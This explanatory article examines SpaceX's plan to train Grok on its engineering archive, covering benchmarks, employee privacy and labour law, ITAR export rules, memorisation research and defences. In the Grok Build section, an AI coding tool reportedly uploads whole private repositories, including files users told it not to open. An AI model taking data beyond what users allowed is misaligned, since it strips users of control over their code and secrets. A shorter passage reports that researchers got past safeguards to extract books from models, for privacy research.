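In July, Basenor suggested watching for published results on engineering tasks, and SpaceX did publish some in the Grok 4.6 card, which has a chapter on physical engineering. The table compares Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 at the "high" effort setting. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. CAD, or computer-aided design, is the software engineers use to draw parts.

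| Test | What the model has to make | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Best rival listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench | Circuits and other electronics | 50.9% | 53.0% | 61.6% (Opus 5) |
| 3DCodeBench | 3D objects, by writing code | 49.8% | 54.0% | 49.9% (Opus 5) |
| CADGenBench | CAD models from a design prompt | 33.2% | 40.9% | 37.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| CADBench | CAD parts with adjustable dimensions | 83.7% | 87.8% | 90.6% (Opus 5) |

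Outside companies ran all of these tests except 3DCodeBench, so the scores are more trustworthy than Musk's promises. They show that Grok 4.6 was a good engineering model, sometimes the best of those compared. None of the tests involves designing a rocket engine or finding out why a launch failed, where SpaceX's experience should matter most.

The pattern of gains doesn't suggest that engineering records helped either. Over the same upgrade, Grok's score rose by 10.4 percentage points on APEX-Agents, which tests work in banking, consulting and corporate law, and by 11.9 on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks. Points on different tests aren't directly comparable, but physical engineering didn't improve far more than everything else. SpaceX's AI unit had also built practice environments for CAD, which might explain why Grok improved more on CADGenBench than on circuits.

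Grok 4.7 scored 64.0 per cent on EEBench at "extra high" effort, 4 points more than Grok 4.6 at the same setting. SpaceXAI's announcement shows a gain of 11 points because it compares the new model at extra high effort with the old one at "high", where it scored 53.0 per cent. The same announcement shows Grok's score on a test of clinical reasoning rising from 48.5 to 56.7 per cent, again with unequal effort settings. Rocket records are unlikely to have improved Grok's clinical reasoning, and much of the improvement must therefore have come from something else.

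Before the release, Musk called the training data strong and unique and said he would be surprised if any model beat Grok 4.7 in real-world engineering, according to The Standard's *SpaceXAI to launch Grok 47 model in 10 days to outpace rivals*. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was already ahead of Grok 4.7 on EEBench at launch, as Deutscher (2026) noted in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. EEBench is a circuit-design test and doesn't cover all of real-world engineering, but it is the engineering test SpaceX chose for its announcement.

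Musk soon rated Grok more modestly. IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026) reports that in September he put Grok 4.7 about level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and expected clear improvements from Grok 4.8, a model with 2.5 trillion parameters. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said Grok 4.8, still unreleased, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 could overtake it within months.

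SpaceX's data may still have helped Grok 4.8, because Musk was comparing whole models and Anthropic had been improving its own in the meantime. But the comparison suggests that a unique archive is not enough to put Grok ahead, since Anthropic built the better model without owning a company like SpaceX.

### A with-and-without comparison

If Grok 5 turns out to be excellent at engineering, Musk will probably credit SpaceX's data, but the scores alone won't show whether he is right. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) lists six changes in a single upgrade: a longer supplemental run, data generated by other models, engineering data, a better training method, new fine-tuning examples and new practice tasks. Any of them could have raised the engineering scores. The base model also changed with Grok 4.7.

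SpaceX could isolate the effect of its records by reusing part of the test of Musk's claim about values. It would train one copy of Grok on its engineering files and another on the same amount of engineering text from elsewhere. Without that substitute text, the first copy might do better only because it had trained for longer. Both copies would also need the same later training, effort setting and software for using tools. Ideally SpaceX would repeat the experiment a few times, since two training runs can differ by chance.

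SpaceX could test both copies on faults that its engineers solved after the date of the newest training file, so that neither copy could have memorized the answers. It would also need problems from companies that make cars, pumps or medical devices. If the SpaceX copy did better only on SpaceX's faults, it would have learned the company's parts and habits, as ChipNeMo learned Nvidia's tools. If it also did better on other companies' problems, Musk would have good evidence that training on the archive improves a model's engineering in general.

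The test would need many problems, because the gain might be small. If each copy solves about half of n problems, chance alone typically moves the difference between their scores by roughly the square root of 0.5/n. With 100 problems that is 7 percentage points, which could hide a gain of 4 points, about what Grok 4.7 added on EEBench. With 2,500 problems it is 1.4 points, so a 4-point gain would stand out. Giving both copies the same problems and comparing their results on each one would reduce the number needed.

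For little extra money, SpaceX could also test the copy trained without the files while letting it search them. Nvidia's results suggest that, on SpaceX's own problems, search would provide a good part of the benefit of training on the files. If it provided nearly all of it, SpaceX could give its engineers a better assistant without training on their work, and each engineer's Grok could search only the files that engineer already had permission to open. The main reason to train on the files would then be to improve the Grok that SpaceX sells to everyone else.

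## What the law requires of an employer

SpaceX almost certainly owns the engineering files it wants Grok to learn from, but ownership alone doesn't determine what it may do with the personal information in them. A failure report, for example, can contain a technician's name, a mention of her sick leave and a colleague's opinion of her work. When Meta's staff asked about privacy, Andrew Bosworth replied that they couldn't opt out on a company laptop. Owning the laptop gives an employer broad legal freedom to use the personal information on it in Texas, less in California and not much in Germany.

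### Who owns the work

US copyright law treats the employer as the author of whatever employees create as part of their jobs. This rule, called work made for hire, applies even if the employee signs nothing. Courts ask whether the company hired the person for that kind of work, whether the person did it mostly during working hours and at the workplace, and whether the person did it at least partly to serve the company. SpaceX's code, drawings and test reports easily meet this test.

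SpaceX doesn't own the copyright in everything in its archive. Freelancers usually keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it over. Suppliers' drawings typically belong to the suppliers, whose contracts with SpaceX may forbid using the drawings for other purposes. An employee who messages a colleague about a divorce probably owns the copyright in the message, because writing it wasn't part of the job. But that copyright gives the sender little protection. The sender would have to register the message with the Copyright Office before suing, and SpaceX would probably cite a federal judge's June 2025 ruling that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use.

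Inventions initially belong to the person who made them, so technology companies have new employees sign agreements that transfer future inventions to the employer. A California statute prevents these agreements from covering an invention that an employee made entirely in their own time and without company equipment, unless it relates to the company's business or came out of the employee's work. Texas has no such statute. The difference hardly matters for Grok, because training a model on the description of a valve doesn't infringe a patent on the valve.

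European law mostly reaches the same result, at least for software, where the employer controls the commercial rights unless the contract provides otherwise. An engineer who objects that "it's my work" will therefore usually lose in either place. But owning the work doesn't give an employer the right to use the worker's face or voice, which is presumably why xAI asked its Skippy tutors to sign separate licences.

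### Reading and recording messages in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law for employees. The main federal law covering their messages is the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, which has different rules for stored messages and messages in transit.

A company that provides an email or chat service may look at the messages stored on it. An employer that runs its own mail system therefore faces little risk under this law when it copies the archive for Grok. Employees' personal accounts have more protection, and an employer that used a captured password to open someone's Gmail would probably break the law.

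The Act forbids intercepting the contents of live communications, but employers can usually rely on consent. One participant's consent is enough, and companies get it through policies that staff accept when they join or log in. The Act also makes an exception for equipment that a business uses in the ordinary course of its work, but courts have read this narrowly for private calls. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry* (1983), a federal appeals court held that an employer could listen to a personal call only long enough to discover that it was personal. Training a commercial AI model on the rest of such a call would be very hard to defend as ordinary business, so a careful employer would get consent.

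New York, Connecticut and Delaware also require employers to notify staff of electronic monitoring. New York's fines, which start at $500 and rise to $3,000 for a third offence, are too small to matter to SpaceX. None of these laws lets an employee refuse monitoring. They probably don't apply when a company reuses files it already has, because they only deal with monitoring.

### California's privacy act

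The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied fully to employees since January 2023. SpaceX must tell its Californian staff what kinds of personal information it collects, why, and how long it will keep each kind. Employees can ask SpaceX to give them a copy of their information, correct mistakes in it or delete it, and the company may not punish them for asking.

The rule on purposes is probably the most useful one against Musk's plan. Without consent, a business may use personal information only in ways that the person would reasonably expect, or for another purpose that is compatible with the reason for collecting it. Training Grok on failure reports would probably pass this test, but training it on private complaints about a manager probably wouldn't, in which case SpaceX would need Californian employees' consent. SpaceX could reply that its policies had always warned staff that work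 messages were company records.

The right to deletion is weaker because the Act has many exceptions, including one for internal uses that match what the employee would expect. But the legislature amended the Act in 2024 to clarify that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. If Grok could repeat an engineer's home address, a deletion request might apply to the model as well as to the file.

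The Act lets employees sue only over certain data breaches. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rest.

### Rules that took effect in 2026

Three sets of state rules relevant to AI training took effect on 1 January 2026, but none gives employees a right to keep their work out of a model.

Under new California regulations, a business must assess the risks before it uses personal information to train some kinds of AI, such as systems that help decide whom to hire or that recognise emotions. Training Grok to design brackets wouldn't count, but a project like Skippy might. The business must also assess the risks before it processes sensitive information, which includes the contents of emails and texts not meant for the business. An email between two friends at SpaceX might qualify.

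A separate California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data and to disclose whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025 to strike this law down.

Texas law generally requires companies to get consent for biometric data, such as face and voice measurements. But the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act exempts AI training from that requirement unless the purpose is to identify particular people.

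American legislators have paid more attention to employers who use AI to judge their staff. In 2025, California's legislature passed a bill on this, the No Robo Bosses Act, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

### Why consent rarely works in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. Consent is one, but people must be free to refuse it and to withdraw it later without penalty. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers it unlikely that employees could refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so employers can rarely rely on consent. If xAI told tutors that the Skippy recordings were a job requirement, their signatures would almost certainly not have counted as valid consent under the GDPR.

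The basis SpaceX would most likely claim is "legitimate interests", which involves a test with three steps:

1. **The interest.** The company must have a lawful, real and clearly stated aim. Making Grok a better engineer should pass.
2. **Necessity.** The company must not be able to achieve the aim just as well with less personal data. SpaceX could remove names from a failure report without making it much less useful for teaching engineering.
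3. **Balance.** The employees' interests and rights must not outweigh the company's. Regulators consider what people could reasonably expect when they handed over the data and how much harm its use could do them.

Musk's aim of making Grok a better engineer is easier to justify than his aim of having it inherit employees' beliefs. Drawings and test results contain little personal data, while the balance of interests is least favourable to the employer for candid messages that reveal beliefs. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health and data that reveals political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. An employer that tells staff it wants a model to inherit their "beliefs" comes close to saying that it will use such data, which legitimate interests alone can't justify.

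Even if SpaceX passed the test, it would have to inform its European employees, and each could object on grounds relating to their own situation. SpaceX would then have to stop using that employee's data unless it had compelling reasons to continue.

### Opinion 28/2024

The European Data Protection Board applied these rules to AI models in its Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. The Board accepted that a developer that passes all three steps can rely on legitimate interests to train a model.

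It rejected the idea that a trained model is automatically anonymous because it consists only of numbers. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from it or get such data by asking it questions. Regulators must judge this case by case, and the developer must document its evidence.

The Board also said that if a developer trains a model unlawfully, a regulator can fine the developer, order it to delete the data or, if milder measures would not be enough, order it to delete the model. If the model is truly anonymous, however, the GDPR no longer applies to its later use. SpaceX would therefore have a strong reason to remove personal details before training, since using a few thousand private chats could otherwise lead a regulator to order the deletion of an expensive model.

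The rules may become looser. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state explicitly that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI training, and to give people an unconditional right to object.

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained. Grok's summary doesn't show whose internal data was used, so an employee would learn little from it.

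### Works councils

In several European countries, employees can also elect a works council to represent them to management. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, and if the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. German courts consider what the equipment can do, so an employer couldn't avoid this requirement by promising, as Meta did, not to use the recordings in performance reviews.

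This rule clearly covers software that records screens, but it may not cover training Grok on old files unless managers could later ask Grok how a particular engineer had performed. French works councils mostly have only a right to be consulted, but that can still delay a project. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended a company's introduction of new AI tools because it had begun using them before the consultation was finished.

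### The Irish inquiry into Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X throughout the EU because X has its European base in Dublin. X changed its policy in July 2024 so that it could train Grok on public posts, and the regulator took X to court that summer. The regulator dropped the case within weeks, after X agreed to permanently limit its use of Europeans' data, according to Engadget's *Ireland's privacy regulator is investigating X's use of public data*.

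On 11 April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully and transparently used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The inquiry was still open in mid-September 2026, when Constantin wrote about SpaceX's talks on buying startups' records. A second inquiry, which the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in February, concerns sexualised images apparently made with Grok, not the posts used to train it.

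The maximum fine is 4 per cent of the whole corporate group's global revenue, which now includes revenue from SpaceX's rockets, satellites and data centres. At the third quarter's rate, the group would bring in about $58 billion in a full year, so the maximum fine would be about $2.3 billion.

The outcome will affect employees' data only indirectly. If X could not lawfully use public posts, SpaceX would struggle to justify using private messages between colleagues. A victory for X would help SpaceX much less, because users of a public website expect strangers to read their posts.

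Two more recent events are closer to the workplace. In November the Irish Data Protection Commission asked X to stop training models on information about other people that Grok Bot had gathered while working for its users. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report summarized in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). On 4 December the regulator announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had given up plans to train on private messages that their AI tools could reach, and wrote that such training "is not compliant with the GDPR".

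The regulator was writing about email and messaging accounts that people connect to AI agents. An employer has a better claim to see work messages than an AI company has to see a customer's email. But the regulator was also concerned about the other people in a conversation, who don't know where their messages will go, and that concern applies equally to office chat. European human rights law treats messages at work as partly private. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a sales engineer whose employer had read his messages to his brother and fiancée on a work account, because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had properly warned him.

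### Whether SpaceX staff can object together

Most American employees who object as a group have some legal protection, even without a union. The US government guide *The National Labor Relations Act (NLRA)* explains that the law covers two or more employees who act together over their terms and conditions of employment. A petition against training Grok on staff messages would very likely be covered. But SpaceX has persuaded the government that this law does not apply to the company.

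The dispute began in June 2022, when employees circulated an open letter that called Musk's public behaviour a "distraction and embarrassment" and asked executives to distance the company from it. SpaceX fired eight engineers involved in the letter. It maintained that they had broken company policies, according to Proskauer's *What's Next After NLRB Dismissal of SpaceX Suit*. In their lawsuit, Lieff Cabraser's *SpaceX Complaint*, the engineers allege that Musk personally ordered the firings.

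The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the Act, issued a complaint against SpaceX on 3 January 2024. SpaceX sued the agency the next day, arguing that its structure was unconstitutional because the president could not freely remove its members and judges. In August 2025 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, found that SpaceX was likely right and kept the NLRB's case on hold.

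SpaceX also argued that it was covered by the Railway Labor Act, a law for railways and airlines. The NLRB's top lawyer rejected this under President Biden. After President Trump fired her, her successor asked the National Mediation Board, which administers that act, for its view. The board sided with SpaceX in *53 NMB No. 8*, issued on 14 January 2026. It reasoned that rockets pass through airliners' airspace on their way up, that SpaceX's website invites any potential customer to email its sales team, and that SpaceX carries letters and care packages to astronauts under contract with NASA. The engineers had replied that Congress never extended the law to spaceflight and that SpaceX chooses its customers.

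The NLRB dropped the engineers' case on 9 February and signalled that it would stay out of future ones, according to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). In June the Fifth Circuit dismissed SpaceX's appeal in the company's suit against the agency, according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Tosses SpaceX Appeal in NLRB Suit After NMB Jurisdiction Decision* (2026).

The change leaves SpaceX employees with much less protection. The Railway Labor Act lacks the ordinary law's broad right for employees to act together without a union. It also makes unions harder to form. Organizers need signatures from half of the company's employees in an occupation, compared with 30 per cent, often at a single site, under the ordinary law, according to Fisher Phillips' *The Railway Labor Act*.

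The mediation board's conclusion may not cover the people who build Grok. It applies to SpaceX and "its employees involved in space transportation operations", which doesn't obviously describe someone who trains language models. The fired engineers had cited a 1963 ruling that airline employees who did no transport work fell outside the railway law. The board set that ruling aside, noting that nobody had argued that the engineers' work was unrelated to transport, so someone whose work clearly is unrelated could still try to rely on it. Fisher Phillips notes that the board has stopped extending the law to companies that an air carrier merely controls, which could help staff at a separate subsidiary. The board also described SpaceX as mainly a launch business that earned the vast majority of its revenue from launches, but by the third quarter of 2026 the space segment brought in only 12 per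 cent of revenue. Even so, an employee can't bring a case before the NLRB unless the agency's lawyers decide to pursue it, and for now they seem unlikely to.

The eight engineers are still suing SpaceX under California law. On 10 November the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, let them continue in open court despite their arbitration agreements (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). The vote was 2–1 (Holland, 2026, *Sexual harassment claims can trump SpaceX's arbitration clauses*). The court relied on a 2022 law that exempts sexual harassment disputes from forced arbitration. That exemption would not cover employees who objected only to the use of their data, so any who signed similar agreements would probably have to argue their case in private.

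### One engineer in three places

An engineer who has designed valves for SpaceX for ten years might have failure reports in the company's archive, along with a long private chat with a colleague about a divorce. If SpaceX announced that it would train Grok on all of it and also start recording screens, the engineer's legal position would depend heavily on where SpaceX employs them.

| What the engineer wants | Texas | California | Germany |
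|---|---|---|---|
| To be told that old files will train Grok | No general right | Yes, for personal information | Yes, with the legal basis |
| A copy of their personal data | No general right | Yes, within 45 days, or 90 if SpaceX extends the deadline | Yes, normally within a month |
| To keep failure reports out | No | Very unlikely | Unlikely once SpaceX removes personal details |
| To keep the private chat out | Very unlikely | Possibly, under the rule on purposes | Probably |
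| To refuse screen recording | No | Usually no | Yes, if a works council blocks it or SpaceX has no legal basis |

Texas's general privacy law excludes people acting as employees. The courts have offered employees little help either. In *McLaren v. Microsoft* (1999), a Texas appeals court held that an employee had no reasonable expectation of privacy in emails on a work computer, even though he had protected them with a password. SpaceX could generally dismiss an engineer who refused to let it train Grok on their work.

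The Californian engineer should first ask SpaceX for a copy of their data, because the reply would show what the company holds and could support a complaint to the state privacy agency. California also bars employers from punishing staff for disclosing information about their working conditions, so the engineer could probably tell a reporter about the screen recording, though not about the valves. State law requires everyone on a confidential call to consent to its being recorded, which would make it harder for SpaceX to record sound.

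The German engineer can object to the use of the chat, and SpaceX would have to explain why it needed the chat to train Grok. If the staff have elected a works council, the council could stop the screen recording before it began. At a small office without a council, the engineer would have to rely on the GDPR and a complaint to the regulator.

Suppose the chat was between the German engineer and the Texan. The German has strong rights and the Texan has almost none, but the Texan's messages may describe the German's divorce. Sorting 25 years of such conversations by country would be slow and unreliable. SpaceX could exclude everyone's private messages, which would protect the Texan too. Or it could do roughly what Meta did and keep its European offices out of the programme, while still collecting whatever their staff had sent to America.

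## Whether secrets can be kept out of the model and inside the company

In July, Musk said SpaceX would leave material restricted by ITAR out of Grok's training. In August, he told employees that Grok would learn from "the sum total" of the company's information, without mentioning an exception. The two statements can't both be literally true, because ITAR covers a large part of what a rocket company knows. The July version is much more likely to be the real plan, since a wilful violation of ITAR can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. But SpaceX would have to find the restricted records before it could leave them out, and if it missed any, Grok might repeat them to a stranger.

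### What ITAR restricts

ITAR includes a list of military items, the US Munitions List. Rockets that can reach orbit are on it, along with their engines and guidance systems, even if they carry only commercial satellites. ITAR restricts "technical data" about these items, which means information needed to design, build, test, operate or repair them. Drawings, photographs and instructions can all be technical data.

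The exemptions cover general principles taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what a product does. An engineer can therefore explain to anyone how a nozzle produces thrust, but can't hand out the dimensions of the nozzle on SpaceX's Raptor engine.

Emailing those dimensions to Germany is an export. Under ITAR, showing them to a foreign national in California is also an export, which lawyers call a deemed export, because the person can take the knowledge home. US citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum don't count as foreign, but an Indian engineer on a work visa does. SpaceX would normally need a licence from the State Department before it let that engineer open the file.

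SpaceX seems to have dealt with this mainly through hiring. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the company for allegedly turning away refugees and people with asylum, whom ITAR treats like citizens. The department dropped the case in 2025. But AI companies hire many researchers on work visas, so SpaceX could break the law before training starts if it gives one of these researchers in its AI unit access to the archive.

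Musk's July exclusion also left out the Export Administration Regulations, Commerce Department rules that, like ITAR, restrict what a company may show to foreign nationals. In 2014 the government moved most commercial satellites from ITAR to these regulations. They probably cover Starlink's satellites, so they might keep SpaceX from using some of the Starlink hardware data that Basenor and IT之家 expected it to use.

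### Sorting 25 years of records

The invented examples below show why sorting the archive would be hard.

| Record | Can SpaceX share it with foreigners? | Problem for an automatic filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training slides on how nozzles work | Yes, if they stick to general principles | They use the same words as restricted files |
| A drawing of a Raptor injector | No | Few, if the drawing has a clear title |
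| "Open the gap to 0.6 mm, like last time" | Probably not, if the gap is in an engine | Nothing in the message mentions a rocket |
| A test report on a Starlink antenna | Perhaps not, under the Commerce Department's rules | A filter built for ITAR would let it through |
| An email with lunch plans and an attached valve drawing | The lunch plans, yes | The filter has to separate the two |

Engineers may never have labelled many of these records, because almost everyone with access to them was allowed to read them. Two similar satellite reports written a year apart may also have started out under different rules because of the 2014 change. Secret work such as Starshield should be easier to exclude, since the government requires contractors to mark classified files and keep them on separate systems.

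People couldn't do the sorting alone. If the archive held 50 million documents and a reviewer spent one minute on each, the job would take more than 400 years of full-time work. SpaceX would surely use an AI model for most of it. If a fifth of the documents were restricted, even a model that caught 99 per cent of those would still let 100,000 into Grok's training data.

The training summary that SpaceXAI published for Europe briefly describes its existing filters. The company removes potentially illegal content with keyword rules and text classifiers, and it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information". It doesn't promise to remove all personal information, which is probably honest. The summary doesn't mention export controls, although SpaceX may not have needed to mention them if it hadn't yet used its engineering files.

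### Whether the model itself could be restricted

ITAR doesn't mention trained models, and how it applies to one trained on restricted documents seems unsettled. A cautious lawyer would argue that technical data is information in any form, so if someone can get a restricted drawing's dimensions out of Grok, its parameters are an unusual way of storing the drawing. SpaceX could answer that no one can read Grok's trillions of parameters as engineering instructions, and that most of what the model learned is general principles. European regulators face a similar question about personal data in models and decide it case by case.

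The US government has treated a model's parameters as a controlled technology before. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting exports of the parameters of the most powerful models, unless the developers had published them. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. But the rule covered models based on how much computing developers had used to train them, so it doesn't settle what happens when the training data is restricted.

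If Grok's parameters were technical data, SpaceX would need licences to let foreign staff work on them or to run the model in a data centre abroad. Even if the parameters weren't technical data, one of Grok's answers could be. SpaceX already sells Grok in the European Union, and if a later version gave a user in Munich the dimensions of a Raptor part, that would be an export.

### How models memorize

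Memorization is a side effect of learning to predict text. Suppose a report mentions a part with serial number 7Q4-8813. Knowledge of English or physics doesn't help a model predict those characters, so training can reduce the error only by storing them. A single appearance usually has little effect, but if the number appears in fifty reports, the model may well learn it.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store. They trained hundreds of small models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, some of them on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorizing them. The models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on ordinary text memorized individual passages until they neared that capacity. Given more text, they relied increasingly on general patterns and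 memorized less of each passage.

If the same figure holds for a model more than a thousand times larger, Grok 4.7's 2.1 trillion parameters could store about 945 gigabytes. The 30 billion tokens assumed earlier for SpaceX's records would take up about 120 gigabytes as plain text, which would fit, but the same parameters also have to store what Grok learns from the rest of its training data. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.5 trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, which is at least 40,000 gigabytes. Grok can't have memorized most of that, and it probably wouldn't memorize most of SpaceX's archive either.

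Models are much more likely to store some passages than others, so an average doesn't show how safe a particular company secret is. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) found that when a passage appeared ten times in the training data, models produced it about a thousand times as often as a passage that appeared once. Morris and colleagues found that models memorized text with rare words the most. Engineering archives have many repeated passages and rare words, since a procedure can go through forty nearly identical revisions and part numbers are rare strings.

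The most alarming measurements come from *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), in which Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang tried to get whole books out of four commercial models, including Grok 3. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book each model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Share of the book | Did the researchers have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
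| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes, and it eventually refused to continue |

These models date from 2025, and their developers may have improved the safeguards since. Harry Potter is also close to the worst case, because the web has many copies of it and many quotations from it. The researchers knew how the book begins. A stranger wouldn't know how a SpaceX test report begins, though a former employee might.

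A model trained on a company's archive can leak its contents too. For *The Secret Sharer* (2019), Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. They recovered some of the credit card and Social Security numbers in the emails, even though these numbers, unlike famous passages, did not have thousands of copies.

Counting copied text probably understates the problem for SpaceX, because ITAR restricts information however it is worded. If Grok explained in its own words how SpaceX cured a dangerous vibration in an engine, a test for memorized text would find nothing, but the answer could still be technical data. Musk wants Grok to learn this sort of lesson, and the more SpaceX-specific engineering it learns, the more it could reveal.

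### What the defences can do

**Filtering** secrets out of the training data is the best defence, because a model can't repeat what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) tested this by removing documents about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after further training on 300 million tokens of biology text, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But losing harmless documents along with the dangerous ones didn't matter in that experiment. If SpaceX discarded everything that might concern an engine, it would comply with ITAR but lose much of the engineering that Musk promised investors.

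**Removing duplicates** takes little compute and makes memorization much less likely. It works well on identical files, but less well on revisions, email replies that quote earlier messages, and a password pasted into thirty different scripts. Deleting all but the newest revision would also delete the history of failures and corrections that makes the archive valuable.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one passage can affect a model during training, partly by adding random noise. Google used it in 2025 to train VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model, and found no detectable memorization. The model performed about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier, which would be unacceptable for Grok. The method's privacy guarantee applies to single passages, so it gives less protection to a fact that appears in hundreds of them.

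**Checking Grok's answers** before users see them can stop it from repeating long passages word for word. This works much less well against paraphrases, and the checker needs a list of the secrets to look for.

**A separate internal model** would let SpaceX keep the restricted files in the training data. Engineers cleared to see them would use one version of Grok, and the public would use another that never trained on them. This is the most sensible arrangement for ITAR material, though it gives up the commercial benefit of that material. Employees could also ask the internal model about files they have no permission to open.

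The AI unit appears to have had internal models of this kind already, and it failed to protect them. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in May that an xAI employee had left an access key publicly visible for two months. Anyone who found it could use private models, some of which appeared to have been fine-tuned on SpaceX data. Philippe Caturegli, a security researcher, said there was no sign that the key gave access to government or user data, but he thought the models might reveal details of work at xAI, Twitter or SpaceX. Tom's Guide's *A leaked xAI security key could put your data at risk* describes a second leak, in which a federal employee accidentally posted a key that gave access to at least 52 private xAI models.

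Secrets could also pass from an internal model to the public one through training data. SpaceXAI confirms in its summary that it uses its own models to generate text for training others. If an internal Grok wrote practice problems about valves for the public model, it might describe a real SpaceX valve.

### The Grok Build uploads

The people who would sort SpaceX's archive have a poor recent record of protecting other people's files. In July 2026 an independent researcher found that Grok Build, the AI unit's tool for programmers, was copying users' entire code repositories to the company's cloud storage. A repository holds a program's code and a history of every change. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* reports that in one test the tool uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much.

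The Stack's *Grok Build uploaded entire code bases to SpaceXAI without telling users* reports that two users checked their own logs and found what they believed were uploads of private repositories. A repository's history keeps deleted text, so uploading it can expose a password that a programmer saved in a file and deleted the next day. OECD's *xAI Grok Build AI Tool Uploaded Entire Private Repositories and Secrets*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, adds that the tool uploaded files even when users had told it not to open them.

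The uploads stopped soon after the researcher published, even though users had not installed an update, so the company had evidently changed something on its own servers. Musk then promised that all user data uploaded before that point would be "completely and utterly deleted". Days later the company acknowledged that it had kept some users' coding data during the tool's early beta. It also turned off data retention by default and published the tool's source code, according to CyberInsider's *SpaceXAI admits Grok retained developer data in open source announcement*.

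Publishing the code was a good response, because programmers can now check what the tool sends. But Axios noted that customers had no clear way to verify the deletion, and that nobody outside the company knew how many customers were affected or whether anyone had looked at their files. Deletion also wouldn't undo any training already done on the files. These reports don't establish that SpaceX trained Grok on the uploads.

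The company had defended the collection as useful for debugging. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud* argues that debugging doesn't require a project's full history or the files where programmers keep passwords. That seems right. The kindest explanation is that somebody found it easier to copy the whole folder than to pick out the relevant files. SpaceX would be tempted to do the same with its own archive, where picking out the relevant files is most of the work.

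If a SpaceX engineer had used Grok Build on flight software in July, the tool might have copied restricted code to storage that foreign staff could open. There is no public evidence that this happened, and SpaceX may use a different version internally.

### Cursor's investigation

Cursor's employees also worried about confidential data. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported that Cursor's engineers had found a potential problem in the weeks before the August release of Grok Bot, which Cursor was developing for SpaceX.

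The two companies were still separate. Cursor (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on 14 August, three days after the Grok Bot launch. If confidential data reached SpaceX before then, it went to another company, and Cursor might have needed permission from the data's owners. Cursor deserves credit for investigating. The investigation shows that people close to the project thought such a transfer was possible, but it doesn't prove that one happened.

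This kind of mistake is easy to make with an agent such as Grok Bot, because its developers want records of what it did so they can improve it. A record of the agent's search for one invoice may include everything else it read in the inbox.

### The November leak

In November the AI unit's own documents appeared on the open web. The cause was the Build feature in Grok's chat, a different product with the same name, which writes a small web app from a user's description and can publish it. Claroc, a security company, tested 43,551 addresses of such apps and found that 37,571 still worked and 35,578 opened without a login, according to 凤凰网's *Grok Build被曝数据暴露* (2026).

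Most of the apps were harmless, such as games and calculators. KIberblick's *Grok Build* (2026) reports that about one in ten contained internal or personal data and that Claroc rated about 2 per cent as serious or critical. The examples included a list of more than 3,500 hospital employees, an intensive-care patient's laboratory results and a time-tracking app with 18 accounts whose passwords were readable in its code.

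Employees of the AI unit and X had made 24 of the open apps. One, a training plan for a new salesperson, gave the addresses of internal systems, and another was a sales map with 594 customer accounts. 24 Канал's *Grok випадково відкрив доступ до внутрішніх даних SpaceXSI та тисяч користувачів* (2026) also lists eight advertising proposals and four working advertising dashboards, but none of the reported material concerned rockets.

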